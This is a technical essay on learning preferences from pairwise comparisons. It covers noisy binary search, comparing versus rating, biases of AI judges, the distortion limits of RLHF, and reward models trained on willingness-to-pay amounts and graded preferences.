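The hidden part of the objective can also be much larger. Cohen-Addad and colleagues describe networks in which a few links are so heavy that they decide every comparison, whether or not the other links are present. But if every link has a weight of 0 or 1 and there are at least four points, comparisons of divisions can recover the whole network.

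### Where people break the assumptions

People's preferences are often not convex. A manager might like a two-page memo or a 20-page report but dislike an 11-page compromise. An assistant that starts at 15 pages and keeps making small improvements could end up at 20 and never discover that the manager likes the memo best. A cutting-plane method could be worse, because it might permanently discard the range that contains the memo.

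The faster methods also assume that the learner can ask about any point. In Richtárik and Mahran's method, with A = 400, the first line search begins at a distance from the starting settings about 1,600 times the greatest possible distance to the best ones. If length were the only setting and the ideal were known to be within five pages of the first draft, the assistant would have to ask about reports about 8,000 pages away from that draft in length. Outcomes may also be impossible to blend. Cohen-Addad and colleagues point out that comparing two permitted combinations doesn't show how either compares with a point halfway between them, so methods that follow slopes don't apply.

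The requirement for exact answers is even harder to meet. When A is only 100, the plane search has to find the lowest cost to within about 5 × 10⁻²³ times LR². The method therefore relies most on comparisons between nearly equal options, which are the hardest for people to answer. Richtárik and Mahran show that majority votes preserve their rate if every answer's chance of being right exceeds 50% by at least a fixed margin, but that condition fails when the chance falls towards 50% as options get closer.

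Correct comparisons can also mislead a learner if they concern different prompts or come from different people. Chen and colleagues give an example that we can apply to a language model with one adjustable setting. Suppose raising the setting improves the model's answer to one prompt by 3 and worsens its answer to another by 1, so the change is good on average. If the gain were 1 and the loss 3, the change would be bad on average, but a person comparing the answers to each prompt would make the same choices. The developers therefore could not tell which way to move the setting, even from an unlimited number of correct comparisons.

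## Allowing for wrong answers

In a plain cutting-plane method, one wrong answer can permanently rule out the true objective. Suppose the manager's weight for brevity, t1, is 0.6, and the assistant offers a choice between a unit of brevity and 0.5 units of accuracy. The manager misreads the question and chooses accuracy. The assistant concludes that t1 is below 0.5, so even if every later answer is right, its estimate can only rise towards 0.5. *Contextual Search in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (2020) describes the same weakness in all methods that narrow a candidate set by binary search.

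### The cost of repeating questions

An obvious protection against wrong answers is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. Suppose each answer is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. This rate is plausible because two such answers would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), the same agreement rate as in the three-day retest of AI responses.

Finding a weight to within 1% of its range takes seven halvings, so five weights take 35 questions. The search succeeds only if the assistant gets the right result for all 35.

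| Times each question is asked | Chance that a majority is wrong | Chance that all 35 majorities are right | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.04% | 35 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 12% | 175 |
| 15 | 0.4% | 86% | 525 |

The cost rises steeply as answers become less reliable. If each answer is right with probability p, the right answers lead the wrong ones by about (2p − 1)N after N repetitions, while chance moves the lead up or down by about √N. The lead becomes dependable only when N is large compared with

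1 / (p − 1/2)²

At 60% accuracy, the assistant would have to ask each question about 170 times, instead of 15, for the same 86% chance of success.

### Lowering probabilities instead of cutting

Repeating each question is inefficient because a question that starts 5–0 gets as many repeats as one that starts 3–2. It also ignores the size of each majority. A better method gives every candidate a probability and raises or lowers it after each answer. According to *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015), the engineer Horstein analysed this method for sending a number over an unreliable channel. The learner always asks about the median, the point with half the probability on each side.

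When answers are 80% reliable, the assistant multiplies the probability on the side of the median that the answer favours by 1.6 and the probability on the other side by 0.4. After the manager's mistake, the range above 0.5 therefore has a probability of 20% instead of zero, and the median moves to about 0.31. If the manager correctly prefers brevity on the next question, the median moves to about 0.43 and the probability that t1 is above 0.5 rises to 32%. A second correct answer raises that probability to 51%, so the range above 0.5 is again slightly more likely than the range below it.

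Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, give a formula for the average number of answers that a method of this kind needs, which they credit to Burnashev and Zigangirov:

(log2 n + log2(1/δ) + log2(p / (1 − p))) / (1 − H(p))

Here n is the number of possible positions, δ is the acceptable chance of failure and H(p) is the uncertainty in an answer, in bits. At 80% accuracy, each answer provides about 0.28 bits. A single search with 35 halvings would take about 143 answers for the same 14% chance of failure, compared with 525 by repetition. Five separate searches of seven halvings each would take more answers than the single search, because each one must be reliable on its own.

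| Accuracy of each answer | Five weights by repetition | Five weights by updating probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 245 | About 140 |
| 80% | 525 | About 250 |
| 60% | About 6,000 | About 2,200 |

In Gretta and Price's experiments, with a billion positions and 60% accuracy, their method used 2.3 times fewer answers than repetition. They also show that growth rates can be misleading. Two earlier algorithms have a better theoretical rate than repetition, but the better of the two needs fewer answers only when n exceeds about 10 to the power of 100 billion.

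*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) extends probabilistic updating to objectives with several weights. For our 35 halvings, its formulas guarantee success within about 525 answers if we update probabilities after each answer, and 2,150 if we repeat each question instead. Both limits are loose, since asking each question 15 times is already enough.

These calculations assume that mistakes are random. Paes Leme, Podimata and Schneider (2022), in *Corruption-Robust Contextual Search through Density Updates*, let an opponent choose which answers are wrong, and the learner doesn't need to know how many will be wrong. In each round, the learner receives a bundle of features and guesses its value, and the answer indicates whether the true value is higher or lower. The learner then multiplies the probability of feature weights that clearly agree with the answer by 3/2, and the probability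 of those that clearly disagree by 1/2. It leaves the probability of weights near the boundary unchanged.

The proof tracks the total probability of the weights close to the true ones. A wrong answer can at most halve this probability, and a right answer to a bad guess, meaning one off by at least ε, increases it by half. Since the probability can never exceed 1, the number of bad guesses is limited. With two weights and ε = 0.1, the learner makes at most about 15 bad guesses, plus 2.7 for every wrong answer.

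### Mistakes near ties

People make more mistakes when the options are close in value, and a search for the best outcome leads towards such pairs. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, assume that the chance of a right answer is at least

1/2 + m × gap^q

up to some ceiling. The gap is the difference in value between the options, and m is a positive constant. If q is 0, the person judges near-ties as reliably as obvious cases. If q is 1, halving the gap halves the person's advantage over a coin toss. The Bradley–Terry model behaves this way near a tie, as does a model in which the person's impression of each value has normally distributed noise.

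When q is 0, the error in the final outcome can shrink exponentially with the number of answers. When q is 1, detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many answers, so the error shrinks only in proportion to the inverse square root of their number. Jamieson and colleagues prove that no method using noisy numerical values can beat this square-root rate. Their method achieves the same rate using only comparisons, adjusting one setting at a time, and doesn't need to know q.

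Comparisons may still fall further behind noisy values as the number of settings grows. With d settings, the error that Jamieson and colleagues guarantee for comparisons is d times the lower limit they prove for noisy values. With ten settings, making up that difference would take 100 times as many answers, though their results don't show whether the extra answers are necessary. Noisy slopes would be more useful than comparisons or values if a person could report them, because the error would fall in inverse proportion to the number of answers.

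These results require a strongly convex cost, which curves upward by at least a minimum amount everywhere. *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2022) also covers convex costs that can be nearly flat around the best point. Its learner compares two points on either side of its current settings, in a random direction, and moves a little towards the preferred one. The average move points downhill, and its length is proportional to the steepness raised to the power q. When q is 1, the learner can therefore infer the steepness from the pattern of mistakes, which it could not do from perfect comparisons.

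The table shows how many times as many answers their method needs, roughly, to halve the final error.

| Effect of halving the gap on the advantage over a coin toss | q | Strongly convex cost | Other smooth convex cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves it | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Reduces it to a quarter | 2 | 16 | 256 |

Comparisons are therefore only slightly less accurate than noisy values when q is 1 and the objective is strongly convex, but much less accurate when q is 2. A q of zero would favour comparisons, but few people could judge two almost identical reports that reliably.

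Gretta and Price avoid the worst of this problem by changing the goal. Their learner accepts any point where the chance of a given answer is close enough to a target, such as between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the manager is that undecided between 10 units of brevity and some amount of accuracy, the two options differ in value by at most about 0.4, which determines t1 to within 0.04. With one unit of brevity, t1 would be determined only to within 0.4.

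### When comparing beats scoring

A comparison contains at most one bit, but people may make smaller errors when comparing than when rating. Shah and colleagues work out which effect is larger when n answers are spread evenly over d items. They assume normally distributed noise with one spread for ratings and another for comparisons. The average squared error in an item's estimated value is then

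ratings: (rating noise)² × d/n

comparisons: at most (5/k²) × (comparison noise)² × d/n

where k is the chance of judging the most different possible pair correctly times the chance of judging it wrongly. The error from comparisons is also at least 0.0008k × (comparison noise)² × d/n. Both formats improve at the same rate as answers accumulate, so the better choice depends on the noise levels and the range of values, not on n or d.

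In most practical cases, these limits don't settle whether comparing or rating works better. If people judge the most different pair correctly 84% of the time, comparing is certain to work better only when rating noise is at least 17 times comparison noise. Rating is certain to work better only when its noise is about 1% of comparison noise.

We can calculate a sharper threshold when all the items are close in value. In that case, recording only which of two items seemed better keeps 2/π, or about 64%, of the information in a numerical difference with the same noise. Comparing items is better than rating them if the noise in a comparison is less than about 1.13 times the noise in a rating. If people compared two items by rating each and subtracting, their comparisons would have 1.41 times the noise of a single rating, so direct comparison has to be at least 20% less noisy than that to be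 better than rating.

In three of their experiments, Shah and colleagues also estimated values from the answers of five people at a time. A rank correlation of 1 means the estimated order matches the true order exactly, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

| Task | Squared error from comparisons | Squared error from ratings | Rank correlation from comparisons | Rank correlation from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
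| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Distances between cities | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons recovered the order better in all three tasks, but ratings recovered the spelling counts slightly better.

The evidence on individual answers is weaker than the 2014 figures suggested. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reports the same seven experiments with several revised numbers. The error rate for numerical estimates of city distances is now 20% instead of 46%, compared with 17% for comparisons. For advertising taglines, comparing now looks slightly worse than rating numerically, with 44% disagreement against 42%. The revised 20% for distances also seems inconsistent with the rank correlation of 0.085, which implies that the combined ratings put only about 54% of pairs in the right order.

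Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise in both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing one. This is harder when the aim is to learn somebody's preferences, because there are no known answers to check against.

### Newer evidence, including AI judges

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both formats on legal work in *JudgmentBench*. They instructed an AI model to write answers at three levels of quality, then asked 51 lawyers either to score them against a detailed rubric or to compare them in pairs. The comparisons favoured the answer intended to be better 66.9% of the time, and the rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

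However, the better answers also tended to be longer. The team reversed this in 300 further comparisons and estimated that length accounted for about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance. Without the effect of length, the lawyers would have chosen the better answer only about 56% of the time. Length may be part of quality in legal work, so its effect isn't necessarily bias. The study also tested rubrics with many separate criteria, which differ from a single overall rating.

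Eight AI graders showed the same pattern as the lawyers, but ratings did slightly better than comparisons in a test on scientific papers. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, had an AI model judge 232 conference submissions from their abstracts. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.422 with human reviewers' scores, while the ranking built from its comparisons had a correlation of 0.410.

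The ratings were much worse for deciding which papers to reject, because 97% of them fell between 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale. With a cut-off of 6, they identified only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below it, against 66.4% for comparisons. Huang and Zhou then repeated the test on 11,513 submissions and moved each method's cut-off to match the true rejection rate. The ratings had put the papers in a reasonable order but in the wrong place on the scale, so with the new cut-offs they agreed with the human decisions slightly better than comparisons did. They also took about a quarter as many calls to the AI model.

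Comparisons can also exaggerate irrelevant differences. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took answers that AI judges had not preferred and made them more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges switched to the altered answer in about 35% of cases when comparing two answers, but in only 9% when scoring each one separately. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, the judges gave them identical scores 85–93% of the time but called a comparison a tie only 2–7% of the time. The judges were open models released in 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

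### Errors that repetition cannot remove

A persistent error is a wrong answer that stays wrong however often the question is repeated. If an important figure appears only in a report's appendix and the manager therefore thinks the report omits it, asking 15 times will produce the same mistake 15 times. High agreement between repeated answers therefore doesn't prove that they are accurate.

*An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2025) studies how well a learner can sort n items, such as reports, when each pair's comparison has the same independent chance of being permanently wrong. The learner cannot reliably recover the true order, because if two reports are neighbours in that order, every other report is better than both or worse than both, and only their direct comparison shows which is better. Among 1,000 reports with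 a 20% error rate, about 200 neighbouring pairs have a wrong direct comparison that no other answer can correct.

Reports further apart are easier to order. If five reports lie between two others, 11 comparisons bear on the order of those two. Together, those comparisons could still point to the wrong order, but the chance of that falls exponentially with distance. *Sorting with Recurrent Comparison Errors* (2017) proves that the chance of reversing two of n items is above 1/n when they are roughly log n places apart. No method can therefore reliably keep every item closer than about log n places to its true position. The total misplacement across all items is also proportional to n.

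Geissmann and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves both limits in time proportional to n log n if the error rate is below 25%. An earlier method by Braverman and Mossel also achieves them, but at a 20% error rate the proven upper bound on its running time is n to the power of about 850,000.

These results are encouraging if the errors are independent, because a learner can ask different questions instead of repeating the same one. A report that wrongly loses one comparison will still win most of the others. But the errors often have a common cause, and then the answers to different questions can be wrong in the same way.

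Suppose shorter reports also have a cleaner layout, which sways the manager by 0.2 for each unit of brevity. The assistant doesn't record layout. The manager's answers will fit a brevity weight of 0.8 perfectly, although the true weight is 0.6, and more answers will only make the assistant more confident in the wrong weight. If the company then gives every report the same layout, the assistant will still give up 0.7 units of accuracy for a unit of brevity, which makes the report worse by 0.1.

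An unrecorded circumstance can also make a consistent person look careless. Suppose brevity has a weight of 0.9 in reports for the board and 0.3 in reports for engineers, and the manager answers equally often about each. Offered a unit of brevity or 0.6 units of accuracy, the manager always chooses brevity for the board and accuracy for the engineers. An assistant that doesn't record the audience sees a 50–50 split and infers that the manager's answers are very noisy and that the weight is 0.6, which is wrong for both audiences.

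### Remedies and their limits

Asking different people helps with errors peculiar to one person, but not with errors that everyone shares. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time on average, but 10% of the questions mislead all of them. A majority of 15 will get almost all the remaining questions right, but the chance that none of the 35 questions is misleading is 0.9^35, so the search succeeds only about 2.5% of the time instead of 86%. Several AI models may not be very independent judges either. Huang and Zhou cite a study of 75,800 conference reviews in which AI reviewers agreed with one another too much.

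For a careful person who makes only occasional mistakes, the learner can tolerate a few contradictions. It can assume a maximum number of wrong answers and discard a candidate only when more answers than that contradict it. Suppose the manager makes at most one mistake in N answers. Each candidate then fits N + 1 possible sets of answers, one with no mistake and N with one mistake. To distinguish 2^35 candidates, we need

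2^N ≥ 2^35 × (N + 1)

so N must be at least 41. Allowing two mistakes raises the minimum to 46. Geissmann and colleagues describe this problem as the Rényi–Ulam game, and report that each extra lie costs about log2(log2 n) more questions when lies are few, or about five in this case. The method is therefore cheap for one or two mistakes, but at 80% accuracy we would expect seven in the first 35 answers.

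Letting people answer "about equal" means they don't have to guess on near-ties. If the manager calls a unit of brevity and 0.5 units of accuracy about equal, and never notices differences below 0.1, then t1 is probably between 0.4 and 0.6. But the width of that band varies between people. In Zhao and colleagues' study of paintings, individual experts declared ties in 0% to 25.7% of their comparisons. Those who declared a larger share of ties tended to agree less with the group's ranking, so some of their ties probably hid real differences.

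Checking the noise model requires both repeating questions to the same person and comparing answers between people. If errors are independent and 20% of answers are wrong, a person asked the same question twice should contradict themselves 32% of the time, and two people with the same objective should disagree equally often. If each person almost never contradicts themselves but the two still disagree 32% of the time, either their errors are persistent or they have different objectives.

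Another check is to count circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With a 20% error rate on every pair, about 16% of triples should be circular. There should be fewer if mistakes occur mainly on close pairs. But someone swayed by layout every time may produce no circles, so the assistant also has to change the layout while keeping the rest of the report the same, and see whether the answer changes. This second test can only detect the influence of things someone has thought to vary.

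## Trade-offs that need a measure of size

Even if people never make mistakes, their comparisons can point to the wrong choice when one decision affects many tasks. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example in which language model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B has better style on two others.

| Prompt | Better model | Value of the improvement |
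|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A | 100 |
| Second prompt | B | 0.2 |
| Third prompt | B | 0.2 |

A is better overall, because fixing the error is worth 250 times as much as both style improvements together. But someone who compares the answers prompt by prompt will choose B twice and A once.

Developers could avoid this choice if they could train a model to give the best answer to every prompt, but training adjusts one network for all prompts, so improving its answer to one can worsen its answer to another. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 examples while training a model with DPO. After training, the model fit the comparisons better overall but fit 27% of those examples worse.

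### What rankings within each prompt leave out

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method can always find the preferred model using only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The proof works like Chen and colleagues' example of the adjustable setting. Suppose one model is better on one prompt and a second model is better on another. Two developers agree about this but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons are identical, so any method must choose the wrong model for one of them.

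The proof assumes that each developer's preferences between models satisfy axioms like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, so that a model's value is a sum over prompts. It considers only one person's preferences at a time, so it doesn't depend on disagreement between people. It also assumes that the answers are noise-free, and it doesn't show how much worse the chosen model might be.

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) measure the loss by distortion, which is the best achievable average value divided by the average value reached by a method that uses only rankings. They treat a pretrained model as a collection of strategies for answering, and further training as learning which strategy to use for which prompts. The model can't tell all prompts apart, so it has to use some strategies for many different prompts.

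In the simplest case, the model uses one strategy for everything. The values below follow the pattern of their example.

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

Strategy C is the best overall, although it isn't the best on any single prompt. In this setting, RLHF is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option a point for every rival it beats on each ballot. A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2, so RLHF chooses A. If C were worth only 0.1 on each prompt, the rankings would be the same, but A would be the best overall. No method that uses only the rankings can choose the best strategy in both cases.

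Zhao, Dai and Awasthi suggest that this is one reason why RLHF has been less successful at teaching models to reason. A model that backtracks, by checking its work and trying again, wastes time on easy problems but gets more hard ones right, much like strategy C. They collected pairs of correct answers to 50 questions, where one answer in each pair used backtracking and the other was direct, and had an AI model act as the annotator. It preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. Since every answer was correct, the test left out problems that a model would get right only by backtracking.

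Their main theorem covers any pretrained model and any method that learns only from rankings. For some objective, the distortion grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. The proof adapts a construction from voting theory. With 100 strategies, for example, the construction divides the prompts into ten equal groups, each with its own favourite strategy. In one group, the favourite is worth 1 and every other strategy is worth nothing. In the other nine groups, every strategy is worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that decide the order.

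The rankings don't show which group has the strong preference, so a method that must use one strategy for every prompt can only guess among the ten favourites. The right one has an average value of 0.109, while guessing gets 0.019, so the distortion is nearly 6. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, it would be about 51.

This is a worst case, and a typical loss could be much smaller. The theorem also requires far more prompts than strategies or internal categories. A model that could recognise all ten groups would use each group's favourite strategy.

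### When people disagree

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies comparisons from people with different objectives. Each person assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1. Their mistakes in comparing answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which a number b sets how consistent everyone is.

Suppose b is 10 and each person makes one comparison. About 4.8% of people value answer X at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 95.2% value X at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The minority almost always choose X, while the majority choose against it only 52.5% of the time. These effects cancel, so X wins half of its comparisons. Any two other answers also split evenly, because each person values them equally. No number of these comparisons can distinguish X from the other answers, although its average value is five times theirs.

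This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. A member of the minority has a preference 100 times as strong as a majority member's, but it moves the probability of their choice only 20 times as far from 50%.

When there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) × (1 + e^−b) / (1 − e^−b)

This is about 1.1 when b is 1 and about 5 when b is 10. Greater consistency makes the problem worse, because strong and moderate preferences then produce nearly the same choices. If each person compared the same pairs many times, the Bradley–Terry model would recover that person's values and the problem would disappear.

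The training method also matters. In Nash learning from human feedback, developers train a model whose answers win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against any other model they could have trained. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of this method never exceeds the formula above, so no method has a better guarantee. RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about b when b is large, even if training can change the model freely. When training has to keep the model close to its starting point, as it usually does, the distortion can grow exponentially with b.

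Pooled comparisons can also be circular even when each person's ranking is consistent. If a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C and two thirds C to A. Dong, Yu and Pourpart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, prove that giving a reward model more detailed features lets it represent the answers better but also makes it account for more of these cycles, which no single score can fit.

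### When comparisons are enough

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove a result that seems to contradict all of this. They show that comparisons are enough to find a nearly optimal policy under three conditions:

- One reward function lies behind all the answers.
- The learner knows the curve that links a difference in reward to the probability of each choice.
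- The curve always rises by at least some minimum slope.

In this method, people compare a run with a fixed reference run many times, and the curve then gives the difference in reward between the two. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can use the resulting rewards. To save effort, people compare only runs that the remaining candidate reward functions score differently.

If these conditions held for the two language models, we could use the mistakes to put the medical error and the style improvements on the same scale. But the number of comparisons the guarantee requires grows with the inverse square of the minimum slope. For the logistic curve, raising the maximum reward difference from 1 to 5 multiplies that factor by about 875. A difference of 0.2 gives a 55% preference, which we could measure with a few thousand answers, but with a difference of 100 we would expect only one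 mistake in about 10^43 answers.

The conditions are also necessary in general. If people never make mistakes, the curve is flat except for one jump, and their choices give only a ranking. If the learner doesn't know the curve, the same choices can support opposite decisions. Suppose people choose the best of three outcomes over the middle one 70% of the time, the middle over the worst 80% of the time, and the best over the worst 90.3% of the time. Two curves fit these figures.

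| | Best | Middle | Worst | Gamble with a 61% chance of the best and 39% of the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values under the logistic curve | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 | −0.02 |
| Values under another curve | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.005 |

The middle outcome is better than the gamble under the first curve and worse under the second. (Wang and colleagues' version has the two chances the wrong way round, which makes the middle outcome better under both curves.) With a richer set of options, the learner might be able to estimate the curve from the data, as in Kallus's method.

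Zhao, Dai and Awasthi show that even a known curve may not help if people's mistakes depend on ratios instead of differences. In their second theorem, the probability of choosing answer i over answer j is

value of i / (value of i + value of j)

The better answer is then chosen two-thirds of the time whether the two answers are worth 100 and 50 or 0.2 and 0.1. The choice frequencies show the ratios within each prompt but not which prompt matters more, so the distortion can grow in proportion to the number of strategies rather than to its square root. The growth is faster because this theorem allows the total value at stake to vary between prompts, whereas the square-root bound holds even if that total is the same for every prompt.

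| Result | Whose objective | Mistakes in the answers | What unlimited comparisons can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Slocum | One developer's | None | They cannot always identify the preferred model |
| Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, first theorem | One | None | Distortion can grow with the square root of the number of strategies |
| Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, second theorem | One | Depend on the ratio of values | Distortion can grow in proportion to the number of strategies |
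| Gölz and colleagues | A different one for each person | Depend on the difference in value | Distortion can be about b/2 or more, with one answer per person |
| Wang and colleagues | One | Depend on the difference in value, through a known curve with a minimum slope | They can find a nearly optimal policy |

The theorems are therefore consistent with each other. The negative results are for cases where either mistakes are not linked to differences in value or the answers of people with different objectives are mixed together.

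For language models, how often people prefer one answer to another is a doubtful guide to how much more they value it. Nearly everyone can agree on a preference even when the difference is trivial, as in Davidson and Marschak's choice between six cents and five. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, just as they will prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so a reward model has to estimate the frequencies from similar pairs.

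### Comparing whole models or gambles

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem applies only to comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so one remedy is to compare across prompts. A developer could ask, "Would you rather fix the medical error or make both style improvements?" The answer is still ordinal, but it is enough to determine which model is better.

Whitfill and Slocum suggest that someone might need weeks to decide which of two general-purpose models they prefer. Comparing the models' responses to a small sample of prompts is quicker, but the sample may leave out a rare medical question that should determine the choice.

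Developers can also find the size of one improvement by varying what they offer in exchange. With the values above, someone should give up the medical fix only for more than 500 style improvements worth 0.2 each, assuming the 500th is worth as much as the first. Developers could also offer a gamble, where a 0.4% chance of fixing the medical error is worth the same as both style improvements for certain. Such small probabilities are hard to judge, and someone who was indifferent at 1% would appear to value the fix at 100 times the two style improvements, not 250 times.

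### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum's own remedy is to ask how much people would pay to replace one answer with another. They then train the reward model to minimise the sum of

(reward of better answer − reward of worse answer − stated amount)²

They prove that, with enough data, this always leads to the preferred model. The proof assumes that people state their amounts accurately and that a dollar has the same value to them no matter how much they have already spent. The second assumption is doubtful for very large differences. Someone with $1,000 who would pay $10 for a better style can't offer 500 times as much for a medical fix.

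Five labellers made more than 25,000 judgements to test the idea, and reported that giving an amount as well as a choice took 6–10% longer than choosing alone. The improvement from the worse answer to the better one was worth 6.34 on the rescaled measure in a pair where the worse answer was just a spreadsheet error message, and 0.13 in a pair where both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly.

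A model trained on the stated amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on choices. Part of this difference may come from the units, because choices alone don't fix the scale of the rewards. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the Bradley–Terry model must be wrong because the stated amounts don't follow a logistic distribution. This argument is weak, because the model assumes a logistic distribution for people's mistakes, not for how the size of the improvement varies across pairs.

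Three training experiments each compared standard DPO with a version that uses the size of each preference. In the first, two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Training with preference sizes favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. This is the most direct evidence, because the test measures what the theorem is about.

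In the second experiment, a separate reward model supplied exact differences in value. Training with these differences achieved a 50% higher average reward than DPO, and it did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. However, the amounts people state would be much less accurate.

The third experiment used the human amounts to train a chatbot.

| Measure | DPO | Training with amounts |
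|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, for differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, for differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training with amounts got about the same number of pairs right, but did better on important pairs and worse on style. This trade-off is intended, though most of the gains are only a few percentage points.

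A dollar is worth more to some people than to others. If a rich labeller offers $20 for a better style and a poorer one offers $5 for correct medical advice, adding up dollars favours style. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, which gives everyone a similar influence. But this also removes real differences, for example if one labeller cares more about the answers or happened to see more serious errors. The labellers also didn't have to pay, so they had little reason to think hard about their amounts. Exaggeration would do harm if it were greater for some kinds of improvement than for others, but not if everyone overstated every amount by the same factor.

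### Graded answers and ties

Judging whether an answer is "slightly better" or "significantly better" takes less thought than naming a price. These grades can also measure differences that are too large for plain comparisons to measure well. Suppose people say "significantly better" when a difference seems larger than 5, and their impressions have the noise that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. They would choose the better answer 98.2% of the time if the true difference were 4 and 99.8% of the time if it were 6, and those rates are hard to tell apart. But they would call the answer "significantly better" 27% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second.

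The problem is turning grades into numbers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) describes how earlier developers chose the numbers by hand. When training Llama 2, Meta tried requiring the better answer to win by an extra margin of 3, 2, 1 or 0, depending on the grade. The team behind the HelpSteer2 dataset instead multiplied each comparison's training weight by 3, 2 or 1.

Using these numbers assumes that the grades are evenly spaced, which can bring back the original mistake. If "significantly better" counts as 3 and "slightly better" as 1, the medical fix outweighs two style improvements, but four outweigh it. With the true values, more than 500 would be needed to outweigh it.

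Afsharrad and colleagues learn the spacing from the data instead. They assume that people choose a grade according to which thresholds the perceived difference exceeds:

P(grade is k or lower) = σ(threshold k − difference in reward)

where σ is the logistic function. Training then estimates the thresholds and the reward model together. A penalty keeps the thresholds from growing without limit, because if the model places every training example between the right thresholds, doubling all the rewards and thresholds improves the fit further.

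The benchmark results are mixed. The version that uses the same thresholds in both directions had the best average score in 7 of 12 tests. In a closer comparison with a standard reward model, it made 35% fewer errors, and the average margin by which it scored the wrong answer higher was 87% smaller. Part of the 87% reduction may reflect a smaller reward scale rather than greater accuracy. On new examples with seven possible grades, it predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time.

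The method tolerated some kinds of bad data. Shifting the labels by one grade had almost no effect, because the thresholds adjusted to the change. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones also did little harm. These tests didn't cover annotators who use the grades differently. If one person's "slightly better" is another's "significantly better", a single set of thresholds will fit neither. Grades also have a ceiling, so an annotator can't show that one "significantly better" answer matters ten times as much as another.

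Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, instead treat grades as numbers and assume that, roughly speaking, individual errors cancel out when averaged over many people. They prove that, under these assumptions, finer grades make a reward model less prone to fitting noise. In their experiments, finer grades improved the reward models, and so did including some ties.

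Zhao, Dai and Awasthi suggest telling annotators to call two answers a tie unless one is much better. In the medical example, both style comparisons would become ties and model A would win. But small improvements would then never count, however many there were. A thousand style improvements worth 0.2 each are together worth twice as much as the medical fix.

### Adding ratings to comparisons

Developers may not need a rating for everything. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi cite a result from voting theory that adding a small number of ratings to full rankings keeps the distortion below a fixed constant. The number of ratings grows in proportion to the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. For 100 strategies, that square is about 44, compared with 4,950 pairs of strategies. But the original result is for ratings per voter, which here would mean ratings per prompt.

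Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, train language models on comparisons together with the gap between the two answers' ratings. With reward measured as in KTO, DPO raises the preferred answer's reward above the other's. Their first method raises it further when the rated gap is larger, by minimising

−ln σ(difference in reward − trust × rated gap)

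where trust is a number the developer chooses. At zero, the method is the same as DPO. Their second method keeps the ordinary DPO loss and adds a separate penalty:

(rated gap − difference in reward)² / (2 × variance of the rated gaps)

The second method applies its penalty only to pairs that have a rating, so it also works when some pairs have none. Even with half of the ratings removed, it did better than DPO.

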